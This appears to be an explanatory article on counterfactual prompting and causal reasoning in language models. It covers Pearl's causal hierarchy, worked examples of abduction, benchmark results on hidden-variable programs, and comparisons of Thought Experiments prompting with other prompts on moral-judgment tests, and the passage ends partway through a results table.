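# Counterfactual prompting for causal reasoning in language models, and how it fails

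## What a counterfactual question asks

Counterfactual prompting means asking a language model how an outcome would differ if some condition were changed, in order to improve or check the model's reasoning. A user who wants to know whether a drug cured a patient might ask whether the patient would have recovered without it. This question is meant to make the model work through what the drug does, whereas asking directly whether the drug worked might only elicit the familiar association between taking it and getting well. The idea comes from the study of causation, where "what would have happened" has an exact meaning, which makes it much easier to tell whether an answer is good or merely fluent.

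A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. It answers a question by continuing the text. The prompt is the text the user supplies, including the question and any background or instructions. The model's stored knowledge consists of the facts and phrases it learned in training.

A zero-shot prompt gives the question with no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before it. Either can call for a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" is often enough to get one. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Self-consistency means sampling several answers to the same question and taking the most common, on the theory that an answer reached by several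 routes is more likely to be right. In *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023) tried counterfactual prompts on moral questions and used these techniques in a typical form, with five worked examples in the few-shot prompts and a vote among five sampled responses.

### Three levels of causal question

Most of this research relies on a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

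An associational question asks which things tend to occur together in observed data. For example, shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and a shop can see this in its receipts. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we have observed x.

An interventional question asks what happens if someone sets a variable to a value, such as what will happen to sales if a shop doubles its price. The shop cannot answer this from old receipts, even if it once charged that price, because market conditions may have been different then. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)), where "do(x)" means that someone set the variable to x.

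A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in an observed case if something had been different. For example, Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary. What would he earn if he had finished? The answer is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Joe's pay would be y if his schooling had been x, given that his actual schooling was x′ and his actual pay is y′.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares the levels using a lawn and a sprinkler, which shows how small the differences in wording can be.

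| Level | Question about the lawn | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Association | If we find the sprinkler off, will the grass be dry? | How often dry grass and idle sprinklers occur together |
| Intervention | If we switch the sprinkler off, will the grass be dry? | What the sprinkler does, across all the kinds of weather there might be |
| Counterfactual | The sprinkler is on and the grass is wet. Would it have been dry with the sprinkler off? | What the sprinkler does, and what the weather was on this occasion |

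Finding the sprinkler off is a clue about the weather, since the gardener may have left it off because of rain, but switching it off yourself is not. In a counterfactual question, the weather has already happened, so you have to work out what it was.

In Pearl's hierarchy, someone who can answer counterfactual questions about a system can also answer interventional and associational ones. But no amount of data from a lower level is generally enough to answer a question from a higher one. Even a perfect drug trial has this limit, because nobody can rerun the lives of the patients who received the drug without it.

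A question is counterfactual in the strict sense when it comes with evidence about a particular case and that evidence bears on the answer. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on wording, with "What if I do?" for interventions and "What if I had done?" for counterfactuals. Grammar is an unreliable guide, however, because a question about an intervention can take either form. Pearl, for example, rephrases the question about doubling the price as what would happen "had the price been twice its current value", and it is still a question about an intervention.

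### Structural causal models and the three steps

Answering questions at the upper two levels requires a model of how the world produces the data. Pearl uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of its causes and unobserved factors. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) writes each equation as V_j = f_j(PA_j, U_j), where V_j is the variable, PA_j is its direct causes (its "parents") and U_j is the unobserved factors. To represent an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

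Two such models can fit the same observations and still disagree about what would happen if somebody acted. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, illustrate this with a well-known correlation of 0.791 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. Call chocolate X and laureates Y, and let the E's be unobserved factors. One model that roughly reproduces the pattern is:

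X = E1, Y = 2X + E2

Another brings in national wealth, E3, as a common cause:

X = E3 + E1, Y = 2E3 + E2

If a decree raises chocolate consumption, X, by one unit, Y rises by two in the model where chocolate causes laureates. In the wealth model, Y stays the same because X does not appear in its equation. A person or language model that has learned only the correlation cannot tell which prediction is right.

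For a counterfactual the equations are still not enough, since one also needs the state of the unobserved factors in the case at hand. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, gives a three-step procedure:

1. Abduction. Infer the unobserved factors of the case from what was observed in it. (Elsewhere the word means reasoning to the best explanation; here it has this narrower sense.)
2. Intervention, which Pearl calls action. Change the condition that the question asks about, and nothing else.
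3. Prediction. Work out the outcome from the changed model, with the unobserved factors held at the values that abduction gave them.

*What is a counterfactual*, an introductory essay on the forum LessWrong, explains the first step, abduction, through games of chance. To say how a game would have gone after a different move, one has to know whether the player would have got the same die roll or a new one, and abduction holds the die roll fixed.

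A guessing game that Pearl describes shows how much this step matters. A player calls heads or tails on a fair coin, winning a dollar if the call is right and losing a dollar if it is wrong. Experiments would show that the call makes no difference, since either one wins half the time. Yet a player who has just won can be certain that the other call would have lost, because the win reveals how the coin fell. The experiments average over both ways the coin can fall.

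Pearl's other example gives less extreme numbers. Suppose a fire starts if and only if there is oxygen in the room and someone strikes a match, and each condition is determined by its own independent fair coin flip. Striking a match then produces fire with probability 1/2, the chance that there is oxygen. Now suppose we see that nothing is burning. This rules out one of the four equally likely combinations, the one with both oxygen and a match. Only one of the remaining three includes oxygen, so the probability that a struck match would have started a fire in this room is 1/3. If a single coin flip determines both conditions, that probability falls to zero, because a room without fire must also lack oxygen. In both cases, striking a match in an experiment would still start a fire with probability 1/2.

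### A worked example

Vashishtha and colleagues generate short computer functions with an input that they keep from the model, and one of these functions is simple enough to follow by hand. It has a visible input x and a hidden variable r, meaning a factor that affects the outcome and whose value the question does not state. The hidden r is a whole number from 2 to 8, with all seven values equally likely. The rule is:

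- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, the output is x + r.
- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, the output is r × x.
- If x is 15 or less, the output is r − x.

Someone runs the function with x = 10 and gets −5. What would the output have been, had x been 20?

The first step is abduction. Since 10 is not above 15, the output came from r − x, so r − 10 = −5 and r = 5. The intervention then replaces 10 with 20 and keeps r at 5. The prediction step runs the rule again with these values. Since 20 is above 15 and 5 is not below 5, the output is 5 × 20 = 100. The table gives the results for every value r might have had.

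| r | Output at x = 10 | Output at x = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8 | 22 |
| 3 | −7 | 23 |
| 4 | −6 | 24 |
| 5 | −5 | 100 |
| 6 | −4 | 120 |
| 7 | −3 | 140 |
| 8 | −2 | 160 |

The observation picks out one row, and the answer stands at the end of it.

Without the observation, "What happens if someone sets x to 20?" is an interventional question. The right answer is then every number in the right-hand column, each with probability 1/7. Their average is about 84, which the function can never return. In Pearl's notation, P(y = 100 | do(x = 20)) is 1/7, whereas the probability of 100 given the observed run is 1.

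An associational question would be about what came out in past runs when x was 20. If the people running the function chose x without regard to r, the records of those runs will resemble the right-hand column. If they could see r and used 20 only when r was 5 or more, the records will contain nothing below 100, and anyone using them to predict the result of setting x to 20 would never expect a 22.

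A wrong answer to the counterfactual question often shows which step went wrong. An answer of −15 comes from correctly finding r = 5 and then putting 20 into the old formula, 5 − 20, although that formula no longer applies. This is the surface answer, which changes the number mentioned in the question but doesn't account for how that change affects the mechanism. An answer that lists all seven possibilities skips abduction. An answer of 25 most likely comes from misreading "below 5" as including 5, which is an error in applying the rule and has little to do with causal reasoning.

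Abduction can leave several possible values. If the observer had learned only that the output at x = 10 was above −5, r could be 6, 7 or 8, and the right answer would be 120, 140 or 160, each with probability 1/3. Most real cases are more like this. A doctor can narrow down a patient's unmeasured traits from how the illness went, but can seldom determine them exactly.

Vashishtha and colleagues use "interventional" differently from Pearl. Their interventional version of a problem is the same problem with r given, so the model doesn't have to infer it, and the answer for x = 20 is again 100. Pearl's interventional question leaves r unknown and averages over it.

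### Three uses of the word

Language model researchers use the word "counterfactual" for at least three different activities, and results from one often provide little evidence about the others.

Counterfactual prompting, in the strict sense, requires the model itself to reason about a changed condition. Ma and colleagues have the model pose and answer what-if questions about a situation before it gives a verdict. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual questions to check sampled answers, and rejects those that fail a consistency test.

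In a perturbation test, a researcher changes one feature of a prompt and observes whether the model's answer changes. Some researchers also call this counterfactual prompting, including Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) in *Compared to What?*. They took 919 patient descriptions from a set of medical exam questions, swapped the patient's gender in each and gave both versions to DeepSeek-R1. Its answer changed in 14.9% of cases, but it also changed in 14.1% after a harmless rewording. In such a test, the model receives two ordinary prompts rather than a what-if question, and the researcher compares the answers. The test measures how the prompt affects the model's answer, so it may reveal a bias or a general instability, but it cannot show whether asking the model "what if" would make it reason better.

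Some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are set in an altered world. Vashishtha and colleagues discuss one from 2024, in which Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100. In base 10 it is 89, so the test usefully shows when a model defaults to the familiar base. But the model is told the new rule and has no hidden facts to infer, so in Pearl's terms the question is an intervention on the base and requires no abduction.

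The term "counterfactual prompting" also has narrower meanings. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024), for example, uses it for a way of scoring multiple-choice questions with a separate query for each option.

### The hope and the main doubt

Counterfactual prompts are meant to address a weakness of the ordinary chain of thought. Ma and colleagues observe that it tends to follow a single line of reasoning, so early assumptions go unexamined. In one of their test items, a narrator cut many children's hair last week, and the task is to judge whether this was wrong. The answer depends on facts that the item leaves out. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model's reasoning tended to stay within the information given. With the counterfactual prompt, its output included questions about why the narrator did it and whether the children were happy with the result.

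Another reason to expect counterfactual prompting to help with causal questions comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a cause makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it. If he is right, asking what would have happened without a factor is the most direct way to find out whether it mattered. To answer properly, a model has to say what the outcome depends on, and a reader can then inspect what it wrote.

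Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model can produce all the language of such an answer without using a causal model. For example, one can learn that altitude affects temperature by collecting measurements from many mountains and cities, or by reading in an encyclopedia that it gets colder higher up. Language models learn the second way. Pearl's hierarchy implies that observations alone cannot settle causal questions, but a model trained on text can get round this because people have already written down their causal conclusions. The model can pick up the pattern of those sentences and recite it, hence the "parrots" in the paper's title. Texts also contain false causal claims, which Zečević and colleagues use to explain why the models are right on some questions and wrong on others.

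Their conclusion, that language models "cannot be causal", is stronger than the argument supports. By their own formal account, a model needs the right causal fact to answer a given question, and a true fact about altitude meets that need even if the model is reciting it. Recitation fails in cases that nobody has written about, such as the function with the hidden r, for which no text in the training data is likely to contain the answer 100. But that prompt states the whole mechanism, so the model needs no causal knowledge of its own and only has to carry out the three steps. The doubt is therefore most serious for open questions about medicine, history or policy, where the model has to supply the mechanism itself and a reader has no table to check it against.

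Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested six models on questions of that open kind. They collected 220 what-if questions, such as what would have followed if smartphones had never caught on, and had another model break each answer into individual causal claims. Half the score measured whether the answer's text supported those claims, and half measured whether the answer covered the mechanisms and constraints that the question called for. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100, and the others scored between 52 and 59. The most common fault in every model's weaker answers was the causal gap, a consequence asserted without an adequate link to the premise. Many also showed premise drift, where the answer slips back into real-world facts, as when an answer about a world without smartphones has people ordering taxis by app.

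These scores measure the written explanation. A low score shows that the text leaves out steps, even if the model represented the mechanism well, and a high score does not establish that the links hold in reality. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their most informative result for anyone considering a counterfactual prompt comes from a smaller experiment, in which they gave GPT-5.5 two prompts designed for counterfactual questions. One raised its score by 2.63 points and the other by 1.35. In a separate comparison, a setting that only called for shorter answers raised the score by 0.96.

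## Choosing a question that needs counterfactual reasoning

A model can answer many "what if" questions without counterfactual reasoning. Suppose a caterer charges $68 a tray and takes 14% off, and a customer who bought six trays asks what eleven would have cost. The answer is 11 × $68 × 0.86, or $643.28, which the model can calculate without using the original order of six.

Vashishtha and colleagues give a version of this problem that does need the original order. The caterer also charges a service fee of an unstated amount on each tray, and the bill for six trays was $353.88. Six trays cost $350.88 after the discount, so the fees came to $3, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78. The fee is the hidden variable, and working it out from the bill is the abduction step.

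Each of their questions has an interventional twin that gives the hidden value, here a fee of $0.50. The old bill is still in the text, but the model can answer without it. A model that solves the twin but fails the original can do the forward calculation, so it probably has trouble inferring the fee.

Someone planning next month's order needs an interventional question, but to find out whether a particular patient recovered because of a drug, you have to ask a counterfactual question and supply the evidence about that patient.

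### Programs with a hidden value

Most of the test consists of short Python programs like the earlier example, with a visible input x and a hidden r. Vashishtha and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet draft templates, which are programs with blanks, and checked the drafts by hand. Some blanks take a number or an arithmetic sign, and others take a whole block of code, so two programs from one template can work quite differently. The test sets contain 500 if-else programs, 480 longer ones with nested conditions, 575 with three hidden inputs, and 480 with while-loops, which repeat a block of code until a condition fails.

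Inferring r can be awkward, as one of the loop programs shows. The program keeps two running totals, both starting at zero, and repeats its steps x times. Each time, it adds r + c to the first total and 2c to the second, where c counts the repetitions from zero. If the first total is then larger than the second, the program subtracts 5 from the first. At the end, it adds the two totals, divides by 5 and rounds down. With x = 10, the program returned 36. What would it have returned with x = 8? No simple equation gives r, because r affects how often the program subtracts 5. But trying whole numbers works. With x = 10, r = 8 gives 35, r = 9 gives 36 and r = 10 gives 37, so r was 9. With r = 9 and x = 8, the program returns 23.

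Several values of r often fit, because many of the programs end by dividing the result by some number and returning the remainder, which can be the same for different hidden values. The prompt therefore asks what the output could have been, and the reply can be scored by exact match or F1. Exact match requires the complete set of valid answers and nothing else. F1 gives partial credit, combining the share of the model's answers that are valid with the share of valid answers it found. If the valid answers are 120, 140 and 160 and the model lists only the first two, it gets zero for exact match and an F1 of 0.8.

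### How large the gap is

For strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, Vashishtha and colleagues report a drop in accuracy of 25 to 40% from the interventional to the counterfactual versions. These are the exact-match scores on the counterfactual programs, in percent:

| Model | If-else | Longer if-else | Several hidden variables | While-loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
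| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |

Their discussion is more pessimistic than these results. They write that reasoning models score below half on the counterfactual programs, but o4-mini does so only when there are several hidden variables. Length alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since o4-mini did better on the longer if-else programs than on the short ones.

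Some of the gap also comes from the scoring. Once the prompt gives r, there is only one right answer, so a model can't lose the point by leaving out a second one. On the short if-else programs, o4-mini scored 91.1 on F1 but 76.2 on exact match, which suggests that many of its failures there were incomplete lists. With several hidden variables, its F1 was only 51.9, so most of those failures were more serious. The counterfactual version also involves more arithmetic, because the model has to work backwards to r before working forwards.

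The word problems are better evidence that abduction itself is difficult, since a problem like the caterer's has a single answer. Models solved fewer of them when the hidden value wasn't given, though the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-4o fell from 93.1% to 68.6%, Llama 3.3 70B from 95.1% to 82.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 79.7% to 73.1%.

### What goes wrong

Vashishtha and colleagues found three recurring failures in the reasoning that models wrote out, and illustrate them with a program that returned 120 for x = 15. The first is enumeration, where the model tries r = 0, r = 1, r = 2 and so on until something fits. The second is assuming a value. In their example, the model writes that the problem is too complex, picks r = 3 and calculates an output of 36 for x = 12. The same arithmetic gives 45 for x = 15, not the observed 120, so a one-line check would have exposed the mistake. The third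 is needless case-splitting, where the model divides the possibilities into cases and subcases and never settles on a value.

o4-mini graded the reasoning from 1 to 5 on planning and on execution, to show where it failed. Planning meant inferring r from the observed run and using it in the new one, and execution meant following the code and calculating correctly. Larger Qwen2.5 models executed better on all four types of program but did not plan better. The model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) got higher planning grades than the one with 32 billion on three of the four types, and higher than the one with 72 billion on two.

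I would be cautious about the planning grades, though, because of how the grading instructions treat enumeration.

They reserve the top grade for reasoning that sets up an equation and solves it for the hidden value, and mark down a model that tries values one by one. In the loop program above, trying values is the sensible method. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) produces the answer key for a similar test this way, by trying candidate hidden values and keeping those that reproduce the observation. A model with a low planning grade may therefore have inferred r by trying values. A model that assumes a value for r, by contrast, ignores the observation.

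### Whether training helps

Vashishtha and colleagues then tried to train small Qwen2.5 models out of these failures, using only if-else programs. One method was imitation, known as supervised fine-tuning. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote out solutions to 5,500 problems, and the small models learned to reproduce them. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the small model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a fully correct answer. The exact-match scores for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

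| Training | If-else | Longer if-else | Several hidden variables | While-loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Imitation | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

Imitation worked well on the familiar type of program but much less well on new types. It helped a little on programs with several hidden variables, made the model slightly worse on loops, and failed on the word problems at every model size. Reinforcement learning improved results on all of these, including the word problems, although the model had trained only on code. On if-else programs, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored far higher than the untrained 72-billion-parameter model, which scored 20.3.

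The gain on loops is small, however, and the model still gets only 8.1% right. After reinforcement learning, its planning grades were the highest of any model's on all the test sets, but execution fell sharply on loops and on problems with several hidden variables. Most of the remaining errors therefore seem to be slips in calculation. The prompts told the models to reason without running code, so a user who allows code could avoid many of those slips.

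The comparison also gave reinforcement learning much more training. It made 576,000 attempts over 1,500 steps, with 16 problems per step and 24 attempts per problem, while the imitating models went through their 5,500 solutions twice. Astorga and colleagues give another reason not to dismiss imitation. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on its own correct solutions to causal problems with made-up variable names. Its accuracy rose from 14.73% to 39.18% on new problems of the same kind, and from 18.26% to 31.07% on medical problems, which were not in its training data. Whether a model learns from its own successes may matter more than whether it is trained by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, though no experiment here separates the two.

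### Is it still counterfactual if nothing is hidden?

Vashishtha and colleagues argue that a counterfactual question "collapses" to an interventional one when nothing is hidden, and that much earlier work has overestimated language models as a result. They are right that the two questions then have the same answer. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) formally defines collapse as the case where knowing the effect of every possible intervention is enough to settle every counterfactual. This happens in any fully deterministic model, but not in Pearl's coin-guessing game.

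One can still reasonably call the question counterfactual, since the method for counterfactuals also covers interventional questions, as *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) sets out. The three steps still give $643.28 for the caterer with no hidden fee, but the abduction step is trivial because there is nothing hidden to infer. A right answer is therefore no evidence that the model can infer a hidden factor.

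Researchers disagree about what counts as a counterfactual. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) takes the strict view that without a sound inference about the background factors, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached". Lin and colleagues require less. They start from questions such as whether 6 is divisible by 2, change the premise, and ask the model to interpret the change and work out what follows. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the task into four stages, none of which is abduction: identifying the variables, building the causal graph, identifying the intervention and reasoning to the outcome. These are useful tests of whether a model can reason from a changed premise, and the scores mislead only when someone cites them as evidence of how a model handles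 past cases with unknown causes.

The charge of collapse is also too broad. *FLEx* (2026) reproduces a CounterBench question that needs abduction, though Vashishtha and colleagues include CounterBench, a set of formal yes-or-no questions, among the benchmarks that don't. In the question, Blorn causes Fizo, either of them causes Plim, and a chain of further causes leads from Plim to Jext. Blorn has a 40% chance of occurring, and we observe Plim. Would Jext occur without Fizo? Fizo happens only through Blorn, so Blorn must have occurred if Plim did. Blorn can cause Plim on its own, so the answer is yes. Without the observation, we could say only that Jext has a 40% chance of occurring.

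The model answered this item incorrectly. It got the abduction step right by inferring Blorn, but then reasoned that Blorn would bring Fizo back, which undoes the intervention. It also concluded that Jext would still occur, but then answered "no".

### Newer models

o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet date from 2025, and a later model gives a very different picture. Astorga and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on small simulated systems, with 3,000 counterfactual and 3,000 interventional questions in each of two sets. With meaningless variable names it got 44.43% of the counterfactual questions right and 45.03% of the interventional ones. With medical content the figures were 60.41% and 61.34%. The gap has all but disappeared.

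Qwen2.5-7B is much older and weaker, but it also shows no real gap on the meaningless names (22.33% and 22.63%). On the word problems of Vashishtha and colleagues, the same model fell from 60.4% to 39.0% when it had to infer the hidden value, so the difference must come largely from the tests rather than from the newer model.

Several features of the newer test make its counterfactual questions easier. Any answer compatible with the evidence counts as correct, so the model needn't find them all. The evidence may also help, because a variable that the intervention doesn't affect keeps its observed value. The model can copy that value, whereas in an interventional question it has to calculate everything. One of the sample counterfactual prompts requires no abduction, because the model only has to give the value of a variable that was observed to be true and then set to false. The test is hard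 mostly because of the size of the system. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on counterfactual questions fell from about 88% with one variable to 5% with ten.

*Caliper* (2026) is further evidence that a question's level in Pearl's hierarchy doesn't determine its difficulty. When anonymous labels replaced the meaningful variable names in a set of causal questions, five models' scores fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points on interventional questions and only 2.7 on counterfactual ones.

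Newer models can also fail by giving noncommittal answers. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) had models label 100 counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92% of the time. It scored 20% on the invalid claims, while the much older GPT-4-Turbo scored 75%. A question that allows "it depends" as an answer may get that answer even when the evidence supports a definite one.

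### Writing a question that requires abduction

Ready-made questions seldom serve. Wang and colleagues collected 611 what-if questions from sources such as Quora and a forum for alternate history, and rejected 64% of them. They wanted a clear premise, enough context and consequences that take some working out, and did not even require a hidden factor. It is usually easier to write the question yourself:

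1. Choose a factor that affects the outcome and leave its value out. Say how it acts and, if you can, what values it might have.
2. Report what happened in the actual case, and make sure the report bears on the hidden factor. If the question is whether a patient would have recovered without a drug, it helps to say that the fever was already falling before the first dose. If you have no such evidence, ask the interventional question.
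3. Vary the hidden value and see whether the right answer changes. Vashishtha and colleagues did this with every word problem and replaced those whose answer stayed the same.
4. Look for shortcuts. The caterer's problem passes the previous check, but it has one: $353.88 divided by 6 and multiplied by 11 is $648.78, which is correct, and the model never has to find the fee. A single delivery charge of unknown size would close off this route. The right answer would then be $646.28, while scaling up the bill would still give $648.78 and ignoring the charge would give $643.28, so a wrong answer would show what the model had done.
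5. Work out every answer that fits the evidence. If there are several, ask for all of them.
6. Write the interventional twin and put both versions to the model several times. If it fails the twin as well, the difficulty is in the rule or the arithmetic, and the hidden factor isn't yet the problem.

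## Asking the model to pose and answer its own what-if questions

Good what-if questions take effort to write, and Ma and colleagues tried having the model write them. They called the method Thought Experiments prompting and tested it in 2023 on Moral Scenarios, part of MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice tests for language models. Each item describes two unrelated actions and asks whether each is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards of 2020. Each item has four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

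### The recipe

In the haircut item, the narrator also wrote down answers while taking a test. Neither action is wrong. The method reaches that answer in five steps, and the output of each step goes into the next prompt:

1. Pose. The model sees the item without the answer options and an instruction to "pose as many detailed moral counterfactual questions as you can". It asked, among other things, whether the children were okay with the haircut, whether it was necessary, and whether the narrator had cheated on the test.
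2. Answer. The next prompt asks for detailed answers and tells the model to point out any moral conflict. The model wrote that the children had agreed, that the aim was to make them look nice, and that the narrator was a hairdresser at a salon.
3. Summarise. The model has to "summarize if I did something morally wrong and why". It wrote five summaries, and all of them cleared the narrator on both counts.
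4. Choose. The model gets its summaries back as a multiple-choice question and picks the best one. Here any choice would have led to the same verdict.
5. Decide. The model sees the chosen summary and the answer options, and gives its final answer. It correctly answered that neither action was wrong.

The choice of summary can matter. In another item, the narrator hides a grandfather's teeth and pushes small children on a swing. Of five summaries, the model picked the only one that doesn't mention the children.

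### The original results

The model was Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. These are its accuracy scores, in percent:

| Prompt | Single answer | Most common of five |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 57.09 | 53.97 |
| Chain of thought | 53.18 | 50.00 |
| Thought Experiments | 66.15 | 66.26 |
| Direct question, five examples | 68.04 | 64.25 |
| Chain of thought, five examples | 75.31 | 78.55 |
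| Thought Experiments, five examples | 72.74 | 80.45 |

Without worked examples, Thought Experiments scored 9 points higher than the direct question. Ma and colleagues also highlight a 16-point gain, but this is over chain of thought with self-consistency, the weakest of the alternatives. Putting five solved examples before the direct question worked slightly better than the whole five-step procedure.

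When both methods had examples, Thought Experiments scored 2.57 points lower than chain of thought. It scored higher only with self-consistency, by 1.9 points. That lead amounts to 17 of the test's roughly 900 questions and could easily be luck.

### Where the gain might come from

Ma and colleagues say the questions fill in circumstances that the items leave out. In the terms used earlier, whether the children agreed to the haircut is a hidden variable. But the item contains no evidence from which to infer it, and the model made up the salon. Although assuming a value was a mistake in the programs with a hidden r, it works here because the answer key is written for ordinary circumstances, and someone who cuts many children's hair is ordinarily a hairdresser.

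The worked examples come closer to counterfactual reasoning. Ma and colleagues wrote them by hand, and most compare doing something with not doing it. In one, the narrator pushes a man into a wall during a demolition. The reasoning given is that the man may get hurt, that he wouldn't have been hurt without the push, and that the push was therefore wrong. This is close to Lewis's idea that a cause makes a difference. Yet with these examples the method had little or no advantage over chain of thought, perhaps because the examples used for the two methods were so alike. Ma and colleagues admit that the differences "can be subtle".

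Other features of the method, such as the answer format, could also have raised the score. The original options are terse, such as "Wrong, Not wrong", and the model has to match its two judgments to the right letter. Ma and colleagues print five ordinary chains of thought for the haircut item, and in two of them the model finds nothing wrong but then picks an option that contradicts this. The last step of Thought Experiments spells the options out ("Scenario 1 is wrong, Scenario 2 is not wrong"), which makes this mistake less likely.

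The prompts also repeat the instruction to consider each scenario, and separating the two scenarios may itself help. In *MMLU’s Moral Scenarios Benchmark Doesn’t Measure What You Think it Measures* (2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Corey Morris found that accuracy was 37% better when models saw one scenario at a time. Morris suggested that the answer options have no meaning on their own, so they require an extra reasoning step, and later noted that the difference seemed to disappear with GPT-4.

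Thought Experiments also draws five responses at each step, even in the single-answer column, while the direct question gets one attempt. More attempts alone probably don't explain the gain, since voting over five responses made both simpler prompts worse when they had no examples. But choosing among written summaries is different from voting, and Ma and colleagues report no run without the choosing step. A fair test would also have to give the simpler prompts as much computation.

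Finally, the task is moral judgment, where human labels determine the right answer and no causal mechanism does. The experiment therefore supports claims about causal reasoning only indirectly. It suggests that what-if questions can lead a model to consider things it would otherwise skip, but the task never required the model to work out what a change would cause.

### A retest on seven models

Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Skin-in-the-Game*, ran Thought Experiments on seven other models as a competitor to their own method. Theirs has the model imagine itself as each person an action affects and weigh the best and worst outcomes. They gave every method the spelled-out answer options, which removes one of the doubts about the original comparison. On 400 items from Moral Scenarios, the accuracy of the four strongest models was as follows, in percent:

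| Model | Direct question | Chain of thought | Thought Experiments | Skin-in-the-Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78 | 80 | 60 | 86 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42 | 52 | 54 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 37 | 50 | 58 |
| Davinci | 38 | 39 | 35 | 51 |

Mistral-7B scored 12 points higher than when asked the question directly, but GPT-4, the best of the models, scored 18 points lower. Sel and colleagues write that Thought Experiments outperforms chain of thought on this test, but their own results for GPT-4 contradict this.

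One of their examples shows how the questions can distract a model from what the text states. The narrator says, "I said my stomach hurt because I felt like leaving work early." Under Thought Experiments, the model generated a question about whether there was a legitimate reason to leave, such as a medical emergency, although the sentence gives the reason. Its response said the verdict depended on many things, including honesty about how bad the stomach ache was, and its final answer was that the narrator had done nothing wrong. The what-if questions didn't cause the error, since the direct question produced the same wrong answer, but they obscured the decisive fact with a list of possibilities. The Skin-in-the-Game prompts, which are about the narrator's motives, led the model to call the stomach ache a false excuse and condemn the lie.

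Thought Experiments did better on two tests where the model must identify which of two actions is wrong. On Moral Stories, GPT-4 rose from 84% with the direct question to 91%, and Mistral-7B from 60% to 81%. On paired items from ETHICS, a set of everyday moral situations, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 81% to 96%, but GPT-4 fell from 97% to 95%. Hedging probably does less harm in this format because a model that finds excuses for both actions can still tell which one looks worse.

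Sel and colleagues don't seem to have reproduced the original sampling. They set the models to give their most likely response every time, and their printed example has only one summary, so the choosing step has only one option. GPT-4's 60% may therefore understate what the full method could do.

Their results are also a reason not to merge the steps to save money. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, their own method scored 71% as a series of prompts but 20% when one prompt contained all the questions. That is worse than guessing, so the merged prompt may have been faulty.

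### Ten prompts on newer models

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing ten styles of prompt on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. One was Thought Experiments, with three summaries to choose from. Another was few-shot chain of thought, with five solved examples, each with a short rationale. A third, plan-and-solve, has the model plan how to reach the decision and then carry out the plan.

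On ETHICS, the models judged whether single actions were acceptable. On Scruples, a collection of real disputes from a Reddit forum, they chose among five labels for who was at fault. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that Thought Experiments used on each item.

| Test and model | Direct question | Few-shot chain of thought | Plan-and-solve | Thought Experiments | Tokens |
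|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS: GPT-4.1 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 13,823 |
| ETHICS: Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 89.5 | 82.0 | 12,840 |
| ETHICS: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 91.5 | 92.8 | 72.4 | 13,257 |
| ETHICS: DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 84.7 | 15,181 |
| Scruples: GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 50.3 | 27.4 | 18,556 |
| Scruples: Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 33.3 | 15,951 |
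| Scruples: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.8 | 60.0 | 41.6 | 15.4 | 14,507 |
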